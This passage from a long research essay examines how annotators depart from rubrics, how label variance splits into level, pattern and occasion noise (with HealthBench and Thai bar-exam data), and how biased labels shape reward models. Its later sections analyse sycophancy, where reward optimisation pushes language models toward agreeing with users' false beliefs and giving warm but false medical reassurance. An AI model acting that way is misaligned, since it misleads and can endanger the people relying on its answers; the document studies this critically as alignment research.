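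Annotators are harder to blame when a project has not made their role clear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, this instruction does not specify whether they should use the company's idea of harm, the community's or their own. An annotator who relies on their own idea is filling a gap in the instruction.

### An expert who overrides a wrong rubric

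Suppose a rubric for medical answers comes with a reference sheet that, because of a typo, lists the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 40 grams instead of 4.0. A model answers that the maximum is four grams. The answer is inaccurate according to the sheet, so its target label is a fail, but a pharmacist working as an annotator passes it.

The pharmacist departed from the rubric but was right about the medicine. Coyne allows that designers may want labels to track an objective standard, in which case they should choose annotators who are good at tracking it. The designers of a medical rubric almost certainly want this. The pharmacist therefore served their purpose by departing from the rubric, even though an annotator who merely extends the designers' judgement would seemingly have to fail the answer.

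Even so, overriding the sheet without telling anyone is a bad solution. Other annotators will follow the sheet and fail the same answer, so the dataset will contain contradictory labels. The designers will see that the pharmacist often disagrees with the reference and may drop the one annotator who is right. If the pharmacist reports the error instead, the designers can correct the sheet and have the affected answers relabelled.

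Rubrics and reference answers are sometimes wrong. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports errors in the expert-written rubrics for 3 of 45 financial research queries. In *RubricCraft* (2026), an audit judged the reference answers wrong on 11 of 19 spreadsheet tasks. Comparing solutions from different models had already cast doubt on those references, so the result does not estimate how common such errors are. *RubricCraft* advises rechecking a reference when independent solvers agree on a different answer. The same advice would apply if three pharmacists separately rejected the dosage sheet, though agreement among annotators would prove nothing if they shared a misconception.

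*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a useful order for such checks, which avoids penalising someone for being right. Physicists reviewing disputed answers first considered whether the problem was well posed and the reference solution correct. If not, they classed the case as a benchmark error and, for two of the benchmarks, repaired the problem or solution where they could. If both were sound, they then decided whether the model or its grader had made the mistake.

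*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* puts several rubric faults into one category: measuring the wrong objective, relying on incorrect assumptions, and imposing strict requirements that the task doesn't need. An objection like the pharmacist's, to an incorrect assumption about a dose, can be checked in a reference book, but whether a requirement is too strict is often a matter of opinion. Rater 2's objection to her relevance criterion couldn't be checked in a reference book either.

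### Three examiners and a missing citation

Experts may also disagree when the rubric is correct but does not cover the case. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear instance from a mock Thai bar examination. Forty-two law students and legal practitioners each answered three questions on partnership and company law. Eight language models also answered them, without the examiners' knowledge.

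Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and model answers. All three marked the same 15 answers from five participants, as did 26 language models. Each examiner and language model worked from the question, the model answer, the candidate's answer and the Bar Council's official grading regulation. The researchers held no session to align the examiners beforehand, because they wanted to see how far the examiners' interpretations differed.

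The regulation bases the score on whether the candidate's final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct final answer scores 0–1 if the reasoning is "unusable", 2–5 if it is "somewhat acceptable", 5–6 if "acceptable", 7–8 if "good" and 9–10 if "very good". The regulation does not define these terms.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa but can handle more than two raters and numerical scores. They studied three of the models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) in most detail:

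| Question | Answers | Alpha, three examiners | Alpha, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' liability and shareholders' meetings | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Directors' authority | 5 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All three | 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The examiners agreed as closely as the models did on the first ten answers, where the researchers believe the regulation determined the marks. They were still not unanimous, since their alpha for the shareholders' question alone was 0.55.

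In the question about directors, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller could demand payment from the company because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who act in good faith. The model answer treated that section as decisive, but some candidates reached the right conclusion without naming it. The regulation does not specify whether this omission makes the reasoning unusable or just less than perfect.

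Examiner A scored three of these answers 1, 1 and 2. Examiner B scored them 7, 7 and 6, and Examiner C scored them 8, 7 and 6.5. On the first answer, A commented that the reasoning left out the decisive provision and deserved minimal credit, while B thought the provision was implicit in the reasoning. The researchers consider both readings consistent with the regulation.

A's general severity does not explain the gap. On the other 12 answers, A's average was 5.5, less than a point below B's and C's, but on these three it was more than five points below. The abstract describes all five answers to the question as cases the regulation leaves open, but the detailed analysis places the split in these three. Without them, the examiners' alpha is 0.73.

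None of the 26 models reproduced A's reading. The researchers classified each model by its average score on the three disputed answers:

- Twenty-two averaged 5 or more, in or near the range of B and C.
- Three averaged between 3 and 5.
- One, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33. It gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5, as A might have done, but gave the third 5.5.

The 22 included large and small models from many companies. Skill at law did not bring models' grades closer to A's either. Among the eight models that also took the exam, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored only 8, but both graded much more like B and C than like A.

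"In or near" is a broad description, however. On the first disputed answer, the three models studied in detail gave 5.5 or 6 and called the reasoning acceptable, a compromise between the two human readings. The comments on the second answer also suggest that graders did not always see the same facts. Claude 4.6 Opus credited the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that the candidate had not named it.

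The sample is very small, and only one examiner held the minority reading. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' overall alpha is −0.09 to 0.71. The study shows that qualified people can fill the same gap in opposite ways, but not how often they do so or how many Thai examiners would agree with A.

It also shows how a gap in a rubric can make a careful annotator look biased. A would seem to be substituting a private standard if a project used B's scores as its answer key, and B and C would if it used A's. A project that chose its model grader for agreement with the panel's average would favour the majority reading, even though nobody had decided it was correct. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends defining the most serious errors and having the examiner review the rubric before marking starts. Adding a sentence about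 missing citations to the rubric would have settled how to score these three answers and made one of the two readings an error.

### Deciding where the fault lies

To identify errors, a project needs a way to tell which items its rubric settles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, do this for pairwise preferences by recording whether each principle favours answer 1, answer 2 or neither. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other, in conflict if two favour different answers, and indifferent if none favours either. Annotators have to use their own judgement when the principles conflict or are indifferent. Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary only if it goes against a consensus. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, would describe such a choice as misreading or ignoring the text.

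Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public preference datasets, using GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured. When the principles agreed on an answer, human annotators had gone against them in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. These figures do not measure how often annotators substituted their own standards for a rubric, because the principles came from a separate project and the annotators had not been applying them. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. The method would be more informative with the rubric the annotators were given. If that rubric ranked or weighted its criteria, it would also settle many of the conflicts that a plain list leaves open.

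Combined with the physicists' practice of checking the reference first, this suggests four steps for handling a disputed label:

1. **Establish what the project wanted from annotators.** If it wanted their own opinions, neither the annotator nor the rubric is at fault, unless the annotator made a slip.
2. **Check whether the rubric settles the item.** Several careful readers should work out independently which label the rubric requires, leaving aside which they would prefer. If they cannot agree, the annotator was filling a gap. The rubric is at fault if the project needs a single answer, as with the Thai regulation. Neither is at fault if the designers meant to leave the matter to annotators, as Google does with local cultural standards.
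3. **Check whether the required label is right.** If it rests on a false fact, like the dosage sheet, or no longer measures what the project cares about, like the violence categories, the rubric is at fault. This applies even when every annotator has followed it.
4. **If the rubric passes these checks, attribute the departure to the annotator.** Showing them the label and the relevant rule will usually separate a slip or a misreading, which they will correct, from substitution, which they will defend.

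## How much of the variation in labels comes from annotators' own standards?

Those four steps deal with one disputed label at a time. To see how much annotators' own standards affect a whole dataset, researchers divide the variation in its labels among possible sources. With the right data, they can separate annotators' general leniency from stable differences in how they judge particular kinds of item. The method does not show whether such a difference comes from substitution, misreading or gap-filling.

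### Dividing a score into parts

Suppose several annotators score the same answers from 0 to 10, and the average of all their scores is 6. The method treats each score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{item} + \text{annotator} + \text{item-by-annotator} + \text{occasion}$$

One annotator's score for one answer starts from a baseline of 6. It rises by 1 because the answer is better than most, and falls by 1 because the annotator is strict and usually scores a point below their colleagues. It rises by 2 because they especially like answers of this kind, and falls by 1 because they are tired that morning, giving 6 + 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 7.

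Each part's variance is its average squared distance from its mean over many scores. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores, so each part accounts for a percentage of the total. Statisticians call this approach generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial, describes it as a way to study how far a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable.

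The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave the unwanted parts the names that many researchers now use. *Precision in the Face of Noise* explains them with examples from radiation oncology. Level noise is the spread of the annotator part, as when one doctor consistently outlines larger areas for treatment than another. Pattern noise is the spread of the item-by-annotator part, as when doctors differ in how they respond to particular types of tumour. Occasion noise comes from passing influences such as fatigue. The three combine as squares:

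$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

If level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise measure 1, 2 and 1 points, their squares are 1, 4 and 1, so pattern noise accounts for two-thirds of the total. *Precision in the Face of Noise* counts occasion noise as a kind of pattern noise, so its formula has only two terms.

Other researchers use the same names for different quantities. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) first define pattern noise as the spread of the items' average labels. They acknowledge that this definition is flawed. If annotators all agree that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and the other 40 implausible, this "noise" is still 0.49, because it measures real differences between the sentences, which belong in the item part.

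### Where a private standard ends up

In the weighted-sum model of an annotator, annotator $i$ gives feature $k$ the weight $v_{ik}$ and has leniency $b_i$. Write $\bar{v}_k$ for the average weight across annotators, $\bar{b}$ for their average leniency and $\bar{x}_k$ for the average value of the feature across items. Rearranging the annotator's score gives the first three parts, and the random term $e$ is the occasion part:

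$$\text{item} = \sum_k \bar{v}_k (x_k - \bar{x}_k)$$

$$\text{annotator} = (b_i - \bar{b}) + \sum_k (v_{ik} - \bar{v}_k)\,\bar{x}_k$$

$$\text{item-by-annotator} = \sum_k (v_{ik} - \bar{v}_k)(x_k - \bar{x}_k)$$

An annotator's unusual weights mostly affect pattern noise, so that is the natural place to look for private standards. Some of their effect can also look like leniency, because an annotator who overvalues warmth will seem generous if most of the answers are warm.

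The decomposition compares each annotator with the average annotator, and the rubric's weights, $w_k$, do not appear in any of its three lines. If every annotator overvalues warmth by the same amount, the differences $v_{ik} - \bar{v}_k$ for warmth are all zero, and the shared departure from the rubric goes into the item part, where it looks like a real difference between answers. Chew and colleagues also put errors common to all annotators in their model's term for item difficulty.

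The running example shows both problems. The faithful annotator and the tone annotator each pass 500 of the 1,000 answers, so neither is more lenient than the other. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, each annotator's labels have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The item part is the variation that their labels share. Both annotators pass the same 450 answers, and if their labels were unrelated they would both pass about 250, so the shared variance is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, or 80% of the total. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

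| Pair of annotators | Variance from items | Variance from leniency | Remainder | Wrong labels out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and faithful | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Faithful and tone | 80% | 0% | 20% | 100 |
| Faithful and careless | About 80% | About 0% | About 20% | About 100 |
| Tone and tone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 200 |

The pair with the most errors has the same decomposition as the pair with none. In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error and noise as the variability of error. Each tone annotator wrongly passes 50 answers and wrongly fails 50, so their average error is zero. To find their shared bias, someone has to know the target labels and average the errors separately for warm and cold answers.

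The table also doesn't distinguish the tone annotator from the careless one. When each annotator judges each item only once, the item-by-annotator and occasion parts of the variation are combined in a single number and can't be separated. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes this limit in its own design, which had one observation for each combination of conditions.

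A second round of judgements separates pattern noise from occasion noise. The tone annotator gives all 1,000 answers the same labels as before, so the whole remainder for that pair is pattern noise. The careless annotator repeats only about 82% of their earlier labels (0.9 × 0.9 for answers labelled correctly both times, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for those labelled wrongly both times), so nearly all of that pair's remainder is occasion noise. Repeat items can therefore show that an annotator is consistent, but not that they are right. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same point about language models used as raters. Agreement between repeated runs of one model with one prompt supports conclusions about only that model and prompt. Showing that the scores measure the intended quality takes other evidence, usually a comparison with trained human raters.

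### Managers and the people who rate them

Some of the largest estimates of how much personal rating habits affect ratings come from workplaces. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two datasets of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions of performance, and the managers also rated themselves.

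| Source of variance | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance, general and on each dimension | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

On these figures, a rating depended more than twice as much on who gave it as on how well the manager performed. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) reports raw correlations that follow the same pattern in another dataset, of 22,420 managers. One person's ratings of a manager on two different dimensions correlated at 0.81 on average, while two people's ratings on the same dimension correlated at 0.21. Raters seem to have formed one opinion of each manager and applied it to every dimension, much as the halo effect would predict.

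The exact percentages are disputed. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the statistical method Scullen and colleagues used gives biased estimates under some conditions, and that the earlier analysis underestimated how much raters in the same role share a perspective. If two bosses agree with each other about a manager but disagree with the manager's subordinates, the difference is not a personal quirk of either boss.

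Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, tried to separate all of these effects at once. They list earlier estimates of individual rater effects ranging from 25% to 62%. In their own two samples, of 392 and 342 managers, effects involving individual raters made up 16.9% and 6.4% of the variance in scores for each dimension, and the raters' roles accounted for much more. Some of the gap between these results and those of Scullen and colleagues comes from differences in the samples and rating forms, but the gap also shows how strongly the answer depends on which sources of variation researchers include.

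A labelling project can have the same problem. If it employs one nurse and one lawyer, it cannot tell whether their labels differ because of personal standards or professional ones. But annotators see the same item, whereas a boss and a subordinate reviewing a manager see different parts of the manager's work, so they may sometimes disagree and both be right. This difference is a good reason not to apply the 62% figure to AI data.

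### Physicians grading medical answers

The most detailed figures for a rubric-based AI dataset come from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. OpenAI had physicians judge whether models' answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, which 186 physicians made using 34 criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

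Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion, and left everything else in a residual:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% is level noise. Most physicians were about equally lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians they identified as outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

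The 15.8% arises mainly because answers meet some criteria more often than others. Knowing the criterion helps predict whether an answer passes, but is much less useful for predicting whether physicians will disagree about it. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly, the criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation, depending on the measure. Across groups of criteria, the disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for those about hedging to 30.0% for those about seeking more context.

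The 81.8% residual is an upper bound on how much physicians' individual standards contribute in particular cases. It also contains gap-filling, misreadings and slips, as well as occasion noise, which can't be separated out because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20–40% of the residual. They base this on a 2017 study by S. L. Jackson and others, in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Biopsies with atypia are notoriously hard to classify, so the range is little more than a guess for HealthBench.

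Borgohain and Mariathas describe the residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but it also includes real differences between cases, because their model has no term for the individual case. If one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another does not, two physicians may agree perfectly that the first meets a criterion about emergency care and the second fails it. The labels differ because the answers differ, yet in this model that difference counts towards the residual.

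The published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement between physicians accounts for about 60% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves a little under 60% for pattern and occasion noise together. This is a tighter upper bound than 81.8% on the share from private standards, but it still includes other causes of disagreement. Neither figure includes standards that all the physicians share, because those would not cause disagreement.

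Borgohain and Mariathas came closer to measuring personal standards when they added a term for how each physician applied each criterion. The criterion's share of the variance fell by half, and the residual stayed the same. This suggests that roughly 8% of the variance may come from physicians who are, for example, consistently strict about one criterion and relaxed about another. Such habits would then account for about three times as much variance as general leniency. But the physicians graded different cases, so part of the 8% may reflect differences in the answers they received.

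### What the physicians disagreed about

HealthBench has tags, which physicians assigned in a separate process, for whether a conversation involves uncertainty and of what kind. Borgohain and Mariathas used them to compare 8,526 cases:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

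Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty, where medicine has no settled answer, multiplied them by 1.01, which is no detectable effect. Perhaps physicians agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. But when a patient leaves out their age or their other medicines, each physician has to imagine the missing details before deciding whether the answer is adequate.

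The physicians seem to be filling in missing context more than replacing the rubric with their own standards, and supplying that context might reduce the disagreement. But the effect is limited, since the tags explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians still disagreed on 13.2% of the cases with no tagged uncertainty.

Other factors explained the disagreement no better. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria that called for a value judgement, but the wording of the criterion and the length of the text together explained only 1.2% of the variation. Physicians were no more likely to agree on cases in their own specialty, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded. A model that predicted disagreement from simple features of the text scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.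 A model that used a numerical summary of the full text's meaning scored 0.485.

Physicians agreed most often about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because physicians can't disagree about an answer they all pass. When Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for most of this overlap, an answer's quality explained about 3% of the variation. The unexplained variation could include conflicts between the rubric and a physician's own standard, as well as ordinary inconsistency.

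### Do personal patterns last?

VariErr, a much smaller dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, includes repeated judgements. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices in writing. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without being told whose they were.

Chew and colleagues used both rounds to model how often annotators departed from the consensus label. On the log-odds scale, the variance was 0.55 between texts, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds. Departures were therefore concentrated on particular texts, though annotators also differed somewhat. The model has no term for how a particular annotator responds to a particular text, so these figures do not measure pattern noise. The analysis also assumes the consensus is correct, so a standard shared by all four annotators could not count as an error.

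*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong et al., 2026) looked for personal patterns in the same annotators' labels and explanations. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. One annotator chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. Their explanations also differed, with one annotator writing the longest and another using the first person most.

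To test whether such differences could have arisen by chance, Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' names among the four explanations for each pair of sentences, repeating this 5,000 times. The real differences in writing style were substantially larger than those in the shuffled data, so they came from the annotators and not just from the sentences.

Chen and colleagues then trained a classifier on 250 pairs of sentences to identify who had produced an annotation, and tested it on the other 250. They converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers and subtracted the part that resembled the original sentences. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. Averaging cancels out the subject matter, which changes from one item to the next,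 and leaves whatever the annotator does repeatedly.

This is good evidence that annotators have stable habits that are hard to see in any one label, but weaker evidence that they have stable standards. The classifier had the explanations as well as the labels, and a person can have a recognisable way of writing without judging by unusual criteria. The study also covers only four annotators, although Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with another four in a paraphrase task.

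### Inconsistency that leans one way

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a reason to doubt that the rest of the residual is random error that would average out with more labels. They studied the datasets PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

The same person often gave very different scores to the same or similar material. One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the same person rated two prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

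In PluriHarms, annotators who were less consistent than the median gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points lower than other annotators' ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a project could not easily have screened these annotators out in advance.

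The new majority verdicts may be no better than the old ones. PluriHarms collects opinions about harm and has no target labels to check them against. Consistency and severity may also be linked partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Removing inconsistent annotators would then favour severe ones, whether or not their judgement is better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

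They also recognise that checks of this kind cannot detect a consistent difference in interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and all three can be consistent. In the running example, a filter for consistency would remove the careless annotator, who repeats 82% of their labels, and keep the tone annotator, who repeats all of theirs.

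## What does a model learn from labels that follow the wrong standard?

A consistency filter would remove the careless annotator's labels from the training data and keep the tone annotator's. That is the wrong choice, because a model can recover the rubric's rule from the careless annotator's labels but not from the tone annotator's.

### Training on the running example

Suppose a developer trains a separate model on each annotator's 1,000 labels, and each model can detect both accuracy and warmth. Training pushes a model to predict the label that each kind of answer usually gets. The careless annotator labels most answers of every kind correctly, so the model trained on those labels learns to grade by accuracy. It can't learn the errors because no feature of the answers predicts them. The tone annotator fails every accurate, cold answer, so the model trained on those labels learns to fail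 them too.

The developer then tests each model on 1,000 new answers with the same mix, using labels from the annotator who supplied its training data:

| Training labels | Rule the model learns | Score against the annotator's labels | Score against target labels | Score on conflict items against target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Careless | Accuracy | About 90% | 100% | 100% |
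| Tone | Warmth | 100% | 90% | 0% |

A developer without target labels sees only the first column of scores, where the model that learned the wrong rule beats the one that learned the right rule by about ten points.

More data fixes the careless annotator's errors but not the tone annotator's. If the training set had only one accurate but cold answer, the careless annotator would mislabel it 10% of the time. With five such answers, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is 0.9%, and with 50 it is negligible. The tone annotator would mislabel all of them, however many there were.

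*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes training reward models of several sizes on 300,000 comparisons, with random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. Performance followed the same trend as without noise, though the fit was slightly looser, perhaps because averaging out the noise takes more samples. The noise came from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the better answer more than an even chance of winning however close the pair is, so repeated labels would favour the right answer.

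Random noise can still do harm when data is limited. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

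Wu also found that the smaller model relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half swapped. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about which answer is better, so they can't have taught the model to favour long answers. The model seems to have used length instead because it was easy to detect.

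The same could happen in the running example. A rule based on tone matches 90% of the faithful annotator's labels and 82% of the careless annotator's, while the accuracy rule matches 100% and 90%. The careless labels narrow the accuracy rule's lead from ten points to eight. If warmth is much easier for a model to detect than accuracy, the model might learn the tone rule even if no annotator cared about tone.

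### When annotators' errors cancel

Adding annotators helps if their differing standards cancel out. Suppose the faithful annotator works with the tone annotator and a third person, who thinks warmth is unprofessional and passes only cold answers. The tone annotator and the third person disagree about every answer, so the faithful annotator always has the deciding vote and the majority label is correct. If a second tone annotator replaces the third person, the majority label is wrong on all 100 conflict items.

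Majority voting requires several labels per item, but preference datasets often have only one label per comparison, so even a small minority of tone annotators has an effect. When two answers are equally accurate but one is warmer, faithful annotators have no reason to prefer either, so if they must choose, they pick the warm one half the time. Tone annotators always pick it. If 20% of the labels come from tone annotators, the warm answer wins 60% of these comparisons (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2). A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits this percentage gives the warm answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, although the rubric implies a lead of zero. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the estimate of this lead more precise but would not reduce it.

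Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that if a share $f$ of the labels comes from annotators whose chance of preferring an answer is shifted by $\delta$, the overall preference shifts by $f\delta$. In the example, $f$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.5, so the warm answer's chance of winning rises by 0.1. They devised the formula for annotators whose judgement changes under prolonged distress. They have not tested whether distress has this effect, but the algebra applies to any shared preference.

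On this account, errors average out if they are independent and centred on the target. Independence is not enough, because tone annotators who have never met still err in the same direction. Correlation between annotators affects how much information their labels contain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured that correlation for annotators of preference data.

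A minority's standard can sometimes even decide which answer comes top. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when annotators differ in ways the model cannot see, standard preference learning in effect combines their views by Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers by accuracy and 40% rank them by warmth:

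| Answer | Rank by accuracy | Rank by warmth | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, cold | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Small error, warm | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Large error, neutral in tone | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The accurate answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The warm answer with a small error beats the accurate one only 40% of the time, but it always beats the worst answer because both groups prefer it. Its average win rate is therefore higher, and the reward model scores it highest, although most annotators correctly preferred the accurate answer. A developer who trained a model to maximise this reward would be training it to choose warm answers with small errors over accurate ones.

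### What happens when a developer optimises the reward

A reward model's errors matter more once a developer uses the reward model to change another model's behaviour. The simplest way to do this is best-of-N selection, in which the other model writes N answers to a request and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

If a model's answers have the same mix as the running example, half are accurate. When a reward model that scores only warmth selects the best of N = 16 answers, the selected answer is almost always warm. Because 90% of warm answers are accurate, accuracy rises from 50% to about 90%. A reward model that has learned entirely the wrong rule can therefore look very successful as long as warmth and accuracy go together. But the share of inaccurate, warm answers doubles from 5% to 10%, and further selection will not remove them because they score as well as accurate,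 warm ones.

The result is much worse on requests where the two qualities conflict. Suppose a patient with back pain hopes to hear that six grams of paracetamol a day is safe. The model gives a curt, correct "no" 80% of the time and warm, false reassurance 20% of the time. Selecting for warmth picks the reassurance whenever at least one of the N answers contains it:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the patient gets false reassurance |
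|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 16 | 97% |

The model could already give the right answer and usually did. If it also wrote kind refusals, they would score as high as the reassurance, and selection would favour neither.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself instead of filtering its answers, but the effect is similar. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training raises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The new probability of an answer $y$ is

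$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. If reassurance scores one point more than the correct answer and $\beta$ is 2, training multiplies the odds of reassurance by $e^2$, or 7.4. Its probability rises from 20% to 65%.

The direction of the change depends on whether the bad answers score higher than the good ones. If the reward model gives some weight to warmth but more to accuracy, the curt "no" still scores higher, and optimisation makes the model more accurate on this request. The model's starting behaviour also matters, because in this idealised setting optimisation cannot amplify false reassurance that the model never gives.

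Shapira and colleagues apply the analysis to sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. They show that a preference for agreement can enter the reward only through comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. These are the conflict items for an annotator who likes agreement. The reward model learns to favour agreement whether the annotator finds the agreeing answer more supportive or shares the user's mistake.

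Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this flaw by adding a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all of them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

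This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whatever the reward favours. It is weaker evidence about annotators, since the experiment began with finished reward models and did not examine the labels used to train them. A reward model might also favour a false answer because it lacks the relevant factual knowledge.

Random noise weakened selection in Wu's experiment, whereas the wrong standard in the paracetamol example made it harmful. Wu trained a reward model with half of the labels swapped and used it to choose the best of up to 64 answers. Its choices were no better than random ones, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels, yet the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of answers grew.

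Pressure towards warmth may also reduce accuracy more directly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models on replies from 1,617 real conversations, rewritten to be warmer but keep the same content. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and the gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so training in general did not cause the extra errors.

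Ibrahim and colleagues used no preference labels or reward model, so their experiment does not show what happens when annotators favour warmth. But it suggests that the running example may be too optimistic in treating warmth and accuracy as separate features, because a model that learns to sound warmer may also learn to avoid telling people they are wrong.

### Misleading test scores in earlier research

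Researchers distinguished random from systematic errors long before language models learned from preferences. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, questioned the convention in computational linguistics that labels are trustworthy at a kappa of 0.8 and tolerable from 0.67 to 0.8. They simulated a dataset to test this because nobody had the true labels for real ones.

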